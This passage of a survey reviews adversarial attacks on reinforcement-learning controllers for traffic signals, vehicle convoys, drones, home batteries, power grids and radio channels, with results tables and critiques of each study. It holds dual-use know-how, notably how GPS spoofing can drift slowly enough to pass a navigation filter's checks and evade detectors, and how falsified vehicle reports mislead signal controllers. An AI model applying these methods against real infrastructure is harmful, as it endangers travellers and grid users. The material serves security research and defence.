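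Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a shortcut. They measured how strongly the policy prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

c(s) = max π(a|s) − min π(a|s)

The attacker acts only when c(s), the strength of the controller's preference between actions, reaches a threshold β, and then pushes the controller towards its least preferred action. In Pong, the preference is stronger when the ball is near the paddle than when it is far away. Across five Atari games, this timed attack did as much damage as attacking at every step, with a quarter as many interventions.

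The shortcut relies on the policy being confident when its choice of action matters a lot. This is plausible for Pong, but a traffic controller could strongly prefer one signal phase even when another would do nearly as well, and the attacker would then waste an intervention.

Lin and colleagues also planned attacks that steer the controller to a chosen state. They trained a network to predict future video frames, sampled 2,000 possible action sequences, kept the 400 that ended nearest the target, and refined the search around those. They falsified the current frame so that the controller took the first action of the best plan, then planned again from the resulting state. The controller reached the target more than 70% of the time. For physical equipment, this is perhaps the more worrying result, because an attacker may want to cause one particular collision rather than lower the average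 score.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues (2021) used the equivalence between attacking and controlling to develop a more direct method. Their adversary is a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a change, which the software clips to the budget. PPO trains the adversary on the controller's negated reward while the controller stays fixed. Training requires no gradients from the policy, but it does require many runs against the controller, which are easy in a simulator and much harder on a live plant.

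Its weakness is size. The adversary has to choose a value for every input, so a controller that takes images gives it thousands of numbers to choose at each step. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, split the job in two. In their method, PA-AD (Policy Adversarial Actor Director), a learned *director* decides which way to push the controller's behaviour, and a separate calculation, the *actor*, finds the observation that does it. For a continuous action the director names a target action â, and the actor solves

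minimise ‖π(ŝ) − â‖ over ŝ in B(s)

The director therefore learns to choose among actions rather than images, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions. The second step can be a simple FGSM attack aimed at the target action, as *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes it. Sun and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained director would produce the best possible attack, but the actor needs the policy's weights.

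They compared the methods on PPO controllers for simulated walking robots. The figures are average returns, and lower means a stronger attack:

| Robot | Readings | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
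| Ant | 111 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Every attack in a row has the same budget, but the results depend heavily on which attack is used. Someone who tested the Ant controller only with random noise would conclude that it loses 7% of its return. Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that their adversary could make robots walk in the wrong direction, so the negative figures mean more than a robot falling over or standing still.

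On HalfCheetah, the older learned adversary did more damage than PA-AD, although the PA-AD paper's abstract says that its attack "universally outperforms" earlier ones. The difference was small given how much single runs varied. With images, PA-AD was much stronger. A DQN that wins at Pong by the maximum of 21 points still won by 20 against the older adversary, which had failed to learn anything useful in the same number of training steps, but lost by 21 against PA-AD. The budget was 0.0002, again far too small for an eight-bit image to represent.

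Every such figure is only an upper bound on the worst-case return, because a stronger attack might push the return lower. If a learned adversary barely reduces the return, the controller may be robust, or the adversary may just have been poorly trained.

The method is now a common testing tool. For example, *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) freezes a trained controller and trains a DQN to attack it. For image inputs, *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses diffusion models, a type of image generator, to guide the attack.

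### Attacks on safety

Recent work also questions whether attacks should target the return. Many controllers for physical equipment come from *safe reinforcement learning*, which maximises reward while keeping a separate safety cost, such as the number of near-collisions, below a limit. MAD can strongly disturb such a controller, but *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it does not target the safety cost. Two alternative objectives capture the danger better. One searches for false observations that raise the predicted safety cost, and the other searches for those that raise the predicted *reward*. A safe controller gives up some reward to stay within its limit, for instance by driving more slowly, so making it pursue more reward can push it over the limit without alerting an operator who monitors only the reward.

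### Attacks without the policy's weights

FGSM, PGD and PA-AD all need the policy's weights. An attacker who lacks them can calculate the perturbation on a *surrogate*, a substitute policy such as the imitation in the Cologne study, and send that perturbation to the real controller. This often works because networks trained for the same task tend to have similar weaknesses.

Huang and colleagues found that attacks did the most damage when computed from the policy's real weights. They did less when computed from a surrogate policy trained by the same algorithm from a different random start, and least when the surrogate's algorithm also differed. In most games, even the weakest attack lowered the return significantly. When the attacker could change a few pixels by a large amount, a surrogate trained by a different algorithm was usually almost as effective as the real weights.

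Those surrogates required access to the training environment. Others require the attacker to observe the controller's responses. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, needed less information about their target: 20 recordings of normal, safe operation. From these, and from practice in a simulator of the same task, they built three models:

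- a surrogate policy π̂, which guesses the action the controller will take
- a dynamics model f, which predicts the next observation
- a score ĉ, which is high when an observation looks unlike the safe recordings

They then used PGD to solve

maximise ĉ( f(o, π̂(o + δ)) ) over every δ within the budget

The attack feeds the false reading only to the surrogate and gives the dynamics model the true one, because a false reading affects the decision but not the physics. It never sends trial inputs to the real controller.

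Fan and colleagues tested their attack on five simulated driving and drone tasks, with three budgets for each. In 12 of the 15 cases, it caused more safety violations than every other attack with the same access. In 7 of those 12, it also beat attacks that could use the controller's own critics. This makes operating logs sensitive, though a company might share them without seeing them as a security risk. The attacker still needs a good simulator and has to read the true observation at every step and be able to alter all of it, which few intruders in a real plant could do.

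### Attacks on commands

An attacker with access to an actuator can change the action without changing the readings. Sun and colleagues point out that, mathematically, attacks on readings and attacks on actions both replace the policy with a different one. If the attacker reports ŝ in state s, the controller behaves as if its policy in s were π(·|ŝ).

In the earlier example of a quantity that grows by a tenth at every step, a sensor bias b changed the command by −k·b. If an attacker adds a constant c directly to the command instead, the system settles at

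x\* = c / (k − 0.1)

Setting c = −k·b gives the same offset as the sensor bias. For gains of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.11, the offset is 2c, 10c and 100c.

An attacker who falsifies readings can cause only the actions that the policy would choose for some observation in B(s). At the Cologne junction, that might be two or three of the eight phases at a given moment, whereas an attacker who controls the command could pick any of them. The second attacker's false command enters after the network, so making the network less sensitive to its inputs does not stop the attack. Only a check closer to the equipment could block that command.

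An attack on commands, by contrast, does not falsify the sensor readings. In the same example, a sensor bias at k = 0.6 kept most of its effect off the display. A false command that moves the system just as far appears there in full, so an operator is more likely to notice it. An attacker who can alter both commands and sensor readings could move the system and hide the movement. *SAJA* (2025) combines the two kinds of attack against teams of learned controllers.

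## What have attacks on traffic signals, vehicles and drones shown?

Attackers of traffic signals, vehicles and drones often have only one limited way in, such as the messages a vehicle broadcasts or the satellite signal a drone uses to locate itself. Researchers have used simulators to measure how much harm an attacker can do with that access.

### Invented queues in Cologne

Saleh and colleagues placed the attacker on the northern approach to the Cologne junction, as a single compromised vehicle or roadside transmitter. It can observe only its own approach and the signal phases, and it can only add vehicles to the queue counts for that approach's two lanes. Encrypting the messages would not stop an attacker who had stolen valid credentials.

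The attacker first watches two simulated episodes of normal traffic and trains its imitation of the controller. Before each decision it then runs ten steps of PGD on the imitation, looking for the false queue lengths most likely to change the choice of phase. The real controller receives those queue lengths. The table gives the average waiting time in seconds, over eight runs with different random traffic:

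| Traffic | No attack | Ten invented vehicles per lane | Twenty per lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lighter | 2.9 | 10.8 | 20.9 |
| Normal | 5.3 | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| 20% heavier | 8.3 | 17.4 | 26.3 |

Drivers on the other approaches bear nearly all of the extra waiting, and the attacker saves little time. With ten invented vehicles per lane, the average wait fell from 2.2 to 1.7 seconds on the attacker's own approach and rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds on the other three. These figures cover only vehicles in the eight controlled lanes, so their average does not match the figures in the table.

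The misled controller changed phase less often, at 54% of decisions instead of 82%, so it did not lose extra time to yellow lights. Instead, it served a nonexistent queue while traffic on the other approaches waited. The attacker's approach to the intersection had a green light 66% of the time, up from 46%.

Saleh and colleagues also trained five more controllers by the same recipe. With ten invented vehicles per lane, their average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, and the individual results ranged from 10.0 to 13.3. So the attack works on more than one network, but the controller in the main experiment did worse than all five, and 15.4 seconds probably overstates the typical damage. (The paper is inconsistent here, since its list of limitations describes all the results as coming from a single controller.)

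### How much the attacker needs to know

The most useful part of the study compares attackers who know different amounts. All of them could change each reading by the equivalent of ten vehicles:

| Attacker | What it knows about the controller | Average wait (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 5.3 |
| Random inflation of the queues | Nothing | 9.8 |
| Imitation trained on one approach | Its phases, and queues and waits on that approach | 15.4 |
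| Imitation trained on all four approaches | Its phases and all sixteen readings | 16.7 |
| White-box, can only inflate its own queues | The weights | 17.0 |
| Always reports the maximum | Nothing | 17.5 |
| White-box, can change any reading up or down | The weights | 56.4 |

The two white-box figures come from a separate set of ten runs, in which the one-approach imitation scored 16.4. The differences among attacks that scored between 15 and 18 seconds are therefore too small to mean much.

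An attacker who knows nothing about the model does as well as one who has its weights because the attacker has so few choices to make. In the previous section's linear example, the attacker needed the weights to work out which readings to raise and which to lower. Here the attacker can only raise two queue counts, and the gradient method raises both to the limit. Always reporting the longest possible queue produces the same result without any calculation.

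Saleh and colleagues say random inflation fails because it spreads the budget instead of concentrating it. Their results are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the wait depends on the average inflation. Random inflation of between zero and twenty vehicles averages ten, and it led to a 16.2-second wait, about the same as a constant inflation of ten.

The imitation was still useful because it let the attacker interfere at 77% of decisions instead of all of them, and choose between causing general delay and winning green time for its own approach to the intersection. A much more selective rule, which attacked only when the imitation rated two phases almost equally good, acted at about 4% of decisions and caused no delay, though a different threshold might have worked better.

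In the last row of the table, the attacker could delete real vehicles and edit all four approaches, and it added more than four times as much waiting as the white-box attacker that had to respect physical limits. A study that ignores those limits could overstate the danger by a similar factor.

Saleh and colleagues conclude that the weakness is the reporting channel and not the policy. They seem right in practice, since keeping the weights secret would not protect the junction. But ruling out the policy goes too far, because the policy determines how the lights respond to a falsely reported queue. Five networks trained in the same way differed by three seconds under the same attack, and nobody tested one trained to expect false reports.

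Saleh and colleagues studied one junction and tested no defences, though they suggest plausibility checks, such as a limit on how fast a reported queue can grow. They also assume that the attacker controls the whole queue count for its approach. They do not claim that one authenticated car could pass itself off as ten, so a real attacker would need either several stolen identities or a compromised device that reports for the whole approach.

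### Thirty drivers in Monaco

Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, studied attackers who wanted to save time. The simulation had 493 vehicles on a road network modelled on Monaco, with learned controllers at 30 junctions. Thirty randomly chosen vehicles worked together, and each could claim to be up to ten vehicles. The group learned through PPO to choose what to claim based on the time, the location and the traffic around the next junction. Nearby members could exchange messages.

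| What the thirty vehicles report | Their average wait (s) | Everyone else's average wait (s) |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 15.3 | 25.3 |
| A random number from 0 to 10 | 3.1 | 34.7 |
| Always ten | 2.0 | 37.6 |
| Whatever the trained policy picks | 1.2 | 40.9 |

Here too, the simple rule of always claiming ten worked nearly as well as the trained policy, giving the group 94% of the policy's reduction in waiting. Unlike the Cologne attacker, these drivers saved a noticeable amount of time, about 14 seconds on an 83-second trip. The other 463 drivers lost an average of about 16 seconds each, although that figure varied a lot between runs. In total, the group saved about seven minutes, while everyone else lost about two hours.

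Qu and colleagues recommend strict certification of vehicles and frequent updates to the signals' policy. They recommend the updates because their attackers needed a long time to learn. Each experiment used about 3,000 training episodes, and they estimate that 1,000 could take at least a year on real roads. But an attacker who always claims to be ten vehicles has nothing to learn, so updating the policy would probably not do much to stop it. Certification addresses the false claims themselves, provided that a vehicle cannot hold several certificates at once.

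### Would a conventional controller do better?

These results don't show that learning causes the vulnerability, because a conventional controller that relies on the same reports may be just as easy to mislead. A conventional controller that ignores reports has other drawbacks.

At the Cologne junction, a fixed-time plan, which runs the same cycle regardless of traffic, gave an average wait of 38.9 seconds with no attacker. The learned controller gave a shorter average wait even when an attacker reported twenty nonexistent vehicles in each of two lanes, so a city that returned to this fixed plan to avoid false reports would increase waits more than this attack would.

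But that comparison may make the learned controller look better than it is. Without an attack, its average wait was 86% shorter than the fixed plan's, whereas the study of IoT-enabled intersections mentioned earlier found 46% less delay than with fixed-time signals. If the gap in Cologne had also been 46%, the fixed plan's average wait would have been about 10 seconds, and ten invented vehicles per lane would have been enough to make waits longer under the learned controller.

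A fairer comparison is with a conventional controller that also responds to traffic reports. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on one such controller, I-SIG, which came out of a US Department of Transportation project. I-SIG contains no neural network. It estimates each approaching vehicle's arrival time from its reported position and speed, then searches for the green times that minimise total delay or queue length.

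The attacker did not know this procedure, so they trained decision trees, which are chains of if-then rules, to imitate it from 30 hours of simulated operation. When the trees ran the signal, total delay rose by only 1.5%. The attacker then used the trees to find the false reports that would change the green times most. One invented vehicle per signal plan, reported as arriving late, raised total delay by 19%. Up to ten invented vehicles raised it by 23%.

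The Cologne attack nearly tripled the average wait, but differences between the two tests may exaggerate how fragile the learned controller is compared with I-SIG. The Cologne attacker had twenty invented vehicles, ten in each lane, and the wait started at only 5.3 seconds, so even a small increase is large in percentage terms. I-SIG also limited each green phase to 30 seconds, whereas the Cologne controller can hold a phase for as long as it keeps choosing it. The same kind of limit would work just as well on a learned controller and might prevent much of the damage.

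Huang and colleagues (2020) describe two protections that real signals may have. The first is that vehicles sign their messages with digital certificates, but this does not help if attackers tamper with the device in their own car, because the false messages then carry a valid signature. The second, hardware in the roadside cabinet, is more useful because it blocks conflicting green lights and enforces minimum and maximum green times regardless of the software's commands.

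Conventional vehicle controllers can fail more violently. In cooperative adaptive cruise control, cars in a convoy broadcast their movements so that they can follow each other more closely than radar alone would allow. van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2017), in *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)*, tested three such controllers, all hand-designed formulas, in a simulated convoy of eight cars. One keeps a fixed distance. Another, named after its designer Ploeg, estimates the acceleration of the car ahead if its messages stop arriving. The *consensus* controller uses data from every car in the convoy. A compromised car in the middle broadcast one false value:

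| False value | Fixed distance | Ploeg | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | No crash | No crash | Crash |
| Speed | Crash | No crash | No crash |
| Acceleration | Crash | Crash | No crash |

Jamming the radio caused crashes with all three controllers. The effect of a false message depends largely on which data the controller's formula uses. For instance, only the consensus controller uses the reported positions directly, and only its cars crashed when those positions were false. It also uses acceleration, but it could tolerate large errors there, probably because each car also takes account of all the others.

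Some of the false values were extreme, such as braking at 30 metres per second squared, about three times what an ordinary car can achieve. Van der Heijden and colleagues wanted to find the maximum damage the attacks could cause, and they acknowledge that plausibility checks could detect most of them.

So controllers without any learning can also cause delays and crashes when they receive false data. But an engineer can see from the formula which messages matter, which is much harder with a neural network, and nobody can plant a backdoor in these controllers through training data. Whether a learned controller degrades more under the same attack is still unknown, because none of these experiments tested both kinds through the same channel with the same attack budget.

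### Four false readings in a left turn

An attacker has many chances to interfere with a traffic signal, but may have only a few seconds to attack a car crossing a junction. In *Sharpening the Spear*, Fan, Lei and Chang (2025) limited their attacker to four time steps in a drive of at most 30. The simulated car had to turn left at a junction without traffic lights, or merge onto a main road from a ramp. Its policy controlled only acceleration and braking, based on the car's own speed and heading and the movements of the six nearest vehicles within 200 metres.

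The attacker is a policy trained with PPO. Like PA-AD, it picks a target action (here an acceleration) and uses a gradient calculation to find the false observation, but it also decides at each step whether to attack. An attacker allowed so few attempts rarely causes a collision by chance during training and may learn nothing. Fan, Lei and Chang therefore trained an "expert" to imitate earlier successful attacks, and penalised the new attacker for departing from it. The penalty shrinks as the attacker improves, so that a mediocre expert doesn't limit it.

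They tested policies trained with PPO, SAC and TD3, a refinement of DDPG that learns two estimates of Q and uses the lower one. The table gives the share of drives that ended in a collision:

| Policy | Task | No attack | Attacker without expert | Attacker with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Left turn | 2% | 54.7% | 63.7% |
| PPO | Merge | 0% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| SAC | Left turn | 1% | 72.3% | 81.2% |
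| SAC | Merge | 1% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| TD3 | Left turn | 1% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| TD3 | Merge | 0% | 65.5% | 56.0% |

The expert-guided attacker used an average of about three false observations per drive. The expert's guidance helped the attacker in all the left-turn tests but not in the merges. There, it made no real difference against PPO and SAC, and attacks on TD3 were less successful with it. The largest gain was against TD3 in the left turn, where the collision rate was roughly double that of the unguided attacker, so testing only the unguided attacker would have badly understated the risk.

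These collision rates are high, but the attacker needs the policy's gradients and can change every input at once, including the car's own speed. Fan and colleagues (2025) do not model any sensor or radio link that would make this possible. The budget of 0.05 per input may also be larger than it looks. If the software divides distances by the 200-metre range, 0.05 is an error of 10 metres, which is a lot when turning across traffic. The experiment shows that a few well-timed errors can cause a crash, but not that anyone could introduce them on a road.

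### False satellite positions

Drones have a more obvious weakness. A transmitter on the ground can imitate the signals of navigation satellites such as GPS and make a drone compute the wrong position, an attack called *spoofing*. The autopilot's motion sensors give some protection. A program called an extended Kalman filter uses them to predict the drone's position, compares the prediction with each satellite reading, and rejects the reading if the gap is too large. Otherwise it moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading.

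This last step is what a patient attacker can exploit. Suppose the false position moves d metres further from the truth with every satellite reading, and the filter corrects its estimate by a fraction K of the gap. In a simplified filter, the gap then changes as follows:

next gap = (1 − K)·gap + d

If an attacker moves the false position a further d from the true one at each reading, and the filter moves its estimate a fraction K of the way towards the false position, the gap between the false position and the estimate levels off at d/K. With d = 0.1 metres and K = 0.2, the gap never exceeds half a metre, but at ten readings a second the estimate is almost 30 metres wrong after half a minute. The gap can stay small while the error grows because the filter compares each false position with an estimate that earlier false positions have already shifted.

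Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, measured how fast such a drift can go with PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. In a simulator they could shift its estimate by about 0.1 metres every 0.1 seconds, or a metre per second, without triggering a rejection. (The paper gives the underlying shift as both 0.0003 and 0.00003 degrees per three seconds. The recorded drift, about 39 metres in 35 seconds, fits the smaller number.)

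They then applied this limit to a TD3 policy in a second simulator. The policy receives the distance and direction to the drone's goal and a depth image, which records the distance to whatever is in front of the drone. An obstacle stood 100 metres ahead, and the goal was 150 metres ahead, either directly behind the obstacle or 30 metres to one side. Without spoofing, the drone reached the goal. It crashed in both layouts when the reported position drifted by 0.1 metres per step in a direction chosen to draw the drone towards the obstacle.

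The attacker did not alter the depth image, so it showed the obstacle throughout. Jung and colleagues suggest that position has too much influence because the network adds the few position values late, after it has condensed the image. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the network's design. They also report example flights rather than a success rate, and they never ran the autopilot and the policy together. A real attacker would have to track the drone's true position throughout, by radar or by eye.

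Panda (2026), in *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, a study from November 2026, fills some of these gaps. It puts the filter, a DDPG policy and the drone's flight controller in one simulation with moving obstacles, and it reports how often missions fail. The filter's check uses the gap y between the predicted and reported positions, scaled by the uncertainty S that the filter expects. For a single direction it is

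D = y² / S

and the check flags a position when D exceeds a threshold. The attacker's false positions depend on the drone's situation and have a maximum size. An automated search tuned this attack for two goals at once: to lower the policy's return as much as possible, and to keep the share of flagged positions low.

The search found attacks that kept this share close to the 5% limit set for normal operation. These attacks cut completed missions from about 98% to between 28 and 29% and raised the median collision rate from 2% to between 70 and 72%. As with the traffic signals, a simpler attack was also effective. Additive error without this search cut completed missions to about 45%, roughly three quarters of the drop caused by the searched attacks.

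However, the search made the attack harder to detect. Panda also tested several other detectors that the search was not designed to evade. Detectors that examined the filter's gaps could barely distinguish the optimised attacks from normal flight, scoring 0.50 to 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two neural networks that monitored the drone's estimated movements raised an alarm in 10 to 15% of flights under the optimised attacks, compared with 30 to 40% of flights attacked with the simpler additive error.

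Panda's drone has no camera that could reveal a false position. It locates each obstacle relative to itself by subtracting its own estimated position from the obstacle's, so one false satellite position misplaces every obstacle as well as the goal. A drone that measured the distance to obstacles directly might do better, although the crashes in Jung and colleagues' simulation suggest that a sensor is not enough if the policy gives its readings too little weight.

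Panda also proves that some small false position will pass the filter's check and still lower the expected return. The proof mainly requires that the policy's action respond smoothly to the estimated position and that a small change in this action affect the return. It does not show how large the loss will be. A conventional planner that steers by the same estimate could easily meet those conditions too. Panda didn't test one, so the extra collisions may be due as much to the false position as to the learned policy.

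## What have attacks on power grids, buildings and wireless networks shown?

A drone that acts on a false position can crash within seconds, while a house battery can respond to false readings for a year with a higher electricity bill as perhaps the only sign. Energy and radio systems also run at very different speeds and give attackers different ways in, so their results should be examined separately before they are compared.

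### A house battery that charges at the wrong time

In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) attacked controllers in CityLearn, a simulator built on data from Californian homes with solar panels. Every hour for a simulated year, the controller decides how much to charge or discharge one house's battery. Its 31 inputs include current and forecast weather, electricity prices, household demand, solar output and the battery's charge. The controller's goal is to draw power from the grid more evenly and to draw less of it.

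CityLearn divides each result by the result for the same house without a smart controller (Broda-Milian, 2024, *The ART of CityLearn*, a thesis on the same work). A score of 1 means the controller makes no difference, and lower scores are better. A PPO controller that chose among 20 charging and discharging levels scored 0.88 for electricity consumption, a saving of 12%.

The attacker can alter the readings before they reach the controller and, for the strongest attacks, has the policy's weights. Ordinary attacks changed about 99% of the PPO controller's decisions, yet consumption rose only to between 0.91 and 0.93. The easiest change to cause may do little harm. For example, if the network gives a score of 3.0 to charging by 40%, 2.9 to charging by 50%, and 1.0 to the best discharging action, an attack has to close a gap of only 0.1 to make the battery charge by 50% instead of 40%, but a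 gap of 2.0 to make it discharge.

The attack that Broda-Milian and colleagues devised, which they call *bifurcation*, targets the second gap. When the controller wants to charge, PGD searches for the false readings that minimise

margin = (highest score of any charging action) − (highest score of any discharging action)

If the margin falls below zero, the battery discharges. When the controller wants to discharge, the attack does the reverse. A SAC controller has a single continuous output y, positive for charging and negative for discharging, so the attack treats y and −y as the two scores. With a budget of 0.05 per input, the results were:

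| Controller | Attack | Consumption | Daily peak | Charging and discharging swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, continuous action | Ordinary PGD | 1.02 | 1.11 | 27% of hours |
| SAC, continuous action | Bifurcation | 1.24 | 1.93 | 96% |
| PPO, 20 discrete actions | Ordinary PGD | 0.89 | 0.92 | 4% |
| PPO, 20 discrete actions | Bifurcation | 0.96 | 1.14 | 26% |

The SAC and PPO controllers performed almost equally well without an attack. Under the bifurcation attack, the house with the SAC controller drew 24% more electricity than it would have with no controller, while the PPO controller still saved 4%.

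Another attack did raise the PPO controller's consumption, to 3.27. The attacker trained a second policy to find the worst possible action each hour, then falsified the readings until the controller took that action. The changes had to be about ten times as large as in the ordinary attacks. They included temperature errors of several degrees every hour, which anyone who looked at the readings would notice.

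### How small and how visible the changes were

Broda-Milian and colleagues then looked for an attack that was hard to detect. They cut the budget to 0.03 for most inputs, left the clock and solar output unchanged, and kept every reading within its normal range. The software scales inputs from 0 to 1, so if the outdoor temperature varies by 30 degrees over the year, 0.03 is an error of about 0.9 degrees.

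This attack raised the consumption score by 0.085 for SAC, by 0.104 for a PPO controller with a continuous action, and by only 0.025 for a PPO controller with discrete actions. Both PPO controllers use the same learning algorithm, so the discrete actions probably explain most of the difference between them. However, the continuous version also needed a different reward and 80 times as much training, and only one trained controller of each design was tested. The discrete controller had no advantage over SAC on a measure of how sharply demand swings from hour to hour, where its score worsened by 0.142 and SAC's by 0.123.

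Maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test that estimates whether two sets of data come from the same source, did not detect the attack when it compared the false readings with the true ones. The false readings resembled the true readings more closely than two random halves of the true readings resembled each other. But when the test compared the changes from one hour to the next, it distinguished the two sets with near certainty. The attack computes each hour's perturbation separately, so its readings vary more from hour to hour than real weather and household readings do.

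That is encouraging for defenders, but the test compared the false readings with the true ones for the same hours. A real defender has only past data for comparison, and new habits or an electric car can also change the patterns in the readings. The test also assessed a whole year of readings at once, whereas an attacker might need to falsify only a few hours at a time of peak demand.

An attacker who had only an imitation of the controller needed a perturbation budget of about 0.06 to eliminate the energy saving with SAC and 0.13 with the discrete PPO controller. Both budgets were above 0.03, the level at which changes became statistically detectable. Random noise had no significant effect even at 0.2.

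Broda-Milian and colleagues also retrained the discrete controller in alternation with a learned adversary. The retrained controller's performance dropped less under every attack, but it used more electricity in normal operation. It also used more under the ordinary attacks than the controller without this training. They advise against the method for this task, though they think it could suit a large storage plant whose failure would affect the grid.

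Misleading one house's battery controller would not threaten a grid, but in a simulation of the Polish grid, an attacker who controlled less than 5% of total demand could set off cascading failures with the right timing. Whether misled battery controllers could do the same remains untested, because the CityLearn simulator does not model the wider grid.

### Cutting the right power line

An attacker can do damage on a transmission grid without falsifying anything. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) attacked controllers from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions in which software has to keep a simulated grid running. Every five minutes the controller can rearrange the connections inside substations or adjust the generators so that no line carries too much power.

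The attacker disconnects real lines and the controller receives correct readings of the result, so the study falls outside the state-adversarial model. The attacker would need control of circuit breakers or physical access to the lines, but storms and maintenance can also disconnect lines, so the results matter even without an attack.

Pan and colleagues trained the adversary with PPO to minimise the controller's reward. It could cut one line every 50 steps, or about every four hours, and could choose from only a sixth of the lines. They excluded any line whose loss caused an immediate blackout. The table shows the average number of steps before a blackout, out of a maximum of 864, which is three days:

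| Controller | Grid | No attack | Random line | Random, favouring heavily loaded lines | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | Small (14 nodes) | 813 | 343 | 322 | 160 |
| KAIST | Larger (36 substations) | 738 | 55 | 44 | 35 |
| PARL | Larger (36 substations) | 864 | 104 | 155 | 7 |

The KAIST and PARL agents had both won competitions. On the larger grid, KAIST lasted less than five hours when lines were cut at random, and only slightly less against the learned adversary. PARL lasted almost nine hours before a blackout under random cuts, but only 35 minutes against the learned adversary. The damage from random cuts is perhaps the most worrying result, because grid operators normally plan to survive the loss of any single line.

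Pan and colleagues did not test a human operator or a conventional controller, so some of this fragility may come from the grid running close to its limits.

The attack also transferred between controllers. An adversary trained against KAIST cut the survival of a third competition entry, NANYANG, from 451 steps to 98, while one trained against NANYANG itself cut it only to 186. By training against a strong controller, the adversary apparently learned which lines the grid depends on, whichever controller runs it. As at the Cologne junction, keeping the weights secret would give little protection, but the attacker does need a strong controller to train against. An adversary trained against a weak controller left KAIST running for 444 steps.

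To harden the KAIST controller, the researchers trained it normally for 100 rounds and then for another 100 while the learned adversary cut lines. Its survival under that adversary rose from 46 steps to 333, or from just under four hours to almost 28. Under random cuts, survival rose from 65 steps to 308. The controller also performed better without an attack, with no blackouts in any of the ten test scenarios. A controller trained against random cuts instead lasted only 24 steps against the learned adversary.

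The recovery is partial and may overstate the controller's robustness, because the adversary stayed fixed while the controller adapted to it. Pan and colleagues did not report training a new adversary against the hardened controller, and a new one might find other lines to cut.

The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found in its own experiments on a 14-node grid that controllers still struggle in adversarial conditions. It also describes the gap between these test grids and real ones as a significant challenge. Researchers have also studied local distribution networks, where *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) applies FGSM and PGD to a voltage controller.

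### Jamming a predictable radio

An attacker with a transmitter in range can interfere with a wireless network without first breaking into it. In *dynamic channel access*, a device repeatedly chooses which frequency channel to use, and a learned policy can predict which channels are likely to be clear. A jammer can also learn to predict which channels the policy will choose.

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a user with 16 channels, two of which were good at any moment. The good pair usually changed at each time slot, following a regular order. The trained user chose a good channel about 95% of the time, or more than 85% when it tried a random channel in one slot out of ten.

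The jammer could block one channel per slot and knew nothing about the user's network, but it had to detect whether it had hit the user's channel and whether the transmission had succeeded, for example by listening for acknowledgements. A jammer that picked at random would hit the user's channel once in 16 tries on average. The learned jammer cut the exploring user's success rate to an average of 14%, about what the user would get by choosing channels at random (two in 16, or 12.5%). When the jammer could transmit in only 30% of the slots, the user's success rate was still only 34.6%.

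The user in this simulation kept learning, so the jammer had to prevent it from adapting to the attacks. The jammer attacked for a while, stopped before the user settled on a new policy, waited for it to return to its old one, and attacked again.

Wang and colleagues (2020) tried three defences:

- Choosing less predictably, with the amount of randomness tied to recent success, brought the success rate up to 39%.
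- Alternating between two policies that share few habits brought it to about 52%.
- Training an imitation of the jammer, and choosing unpredictably only when the imitation expected an attack, brought it to about 90%.

The last result is impressive, but it relies on the attacker being a learning jammer of a known type. The first result was also better because the user could tell whether a jammed channel had been good beforehand. Without that information, the result was about 30%.

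Jamming can also ruin a controller that tries to learn its way out. Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar (2021), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control*, simulated two pairs of radios that chose among four channels and five power levels. Each pair's data rate is

rate = log₂(1 + signal / (interference + noise))

When a signal is 15 times as strong as the noise, the rate is log₂(1 + 15) = 4. If a jammer adds interference 14 times as strong as the noise, the signal is only as strong as the noise and interference combined, and the rate drops to log₂(1 + 1) = 1.

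The jammer could block two channels at once, with the same maximum power as each user, and could eavesdrop on the users' reported rates. It cut their combined rate from 8.4 to less than 1.5, nearly as low as a perfect jammer would have. When the users retrained during the attack, their policy eventually collapsed. Transmitting rarely brought a reward, and a lone transmitter avoided interference from the other pair, so the network learned not to transmit.

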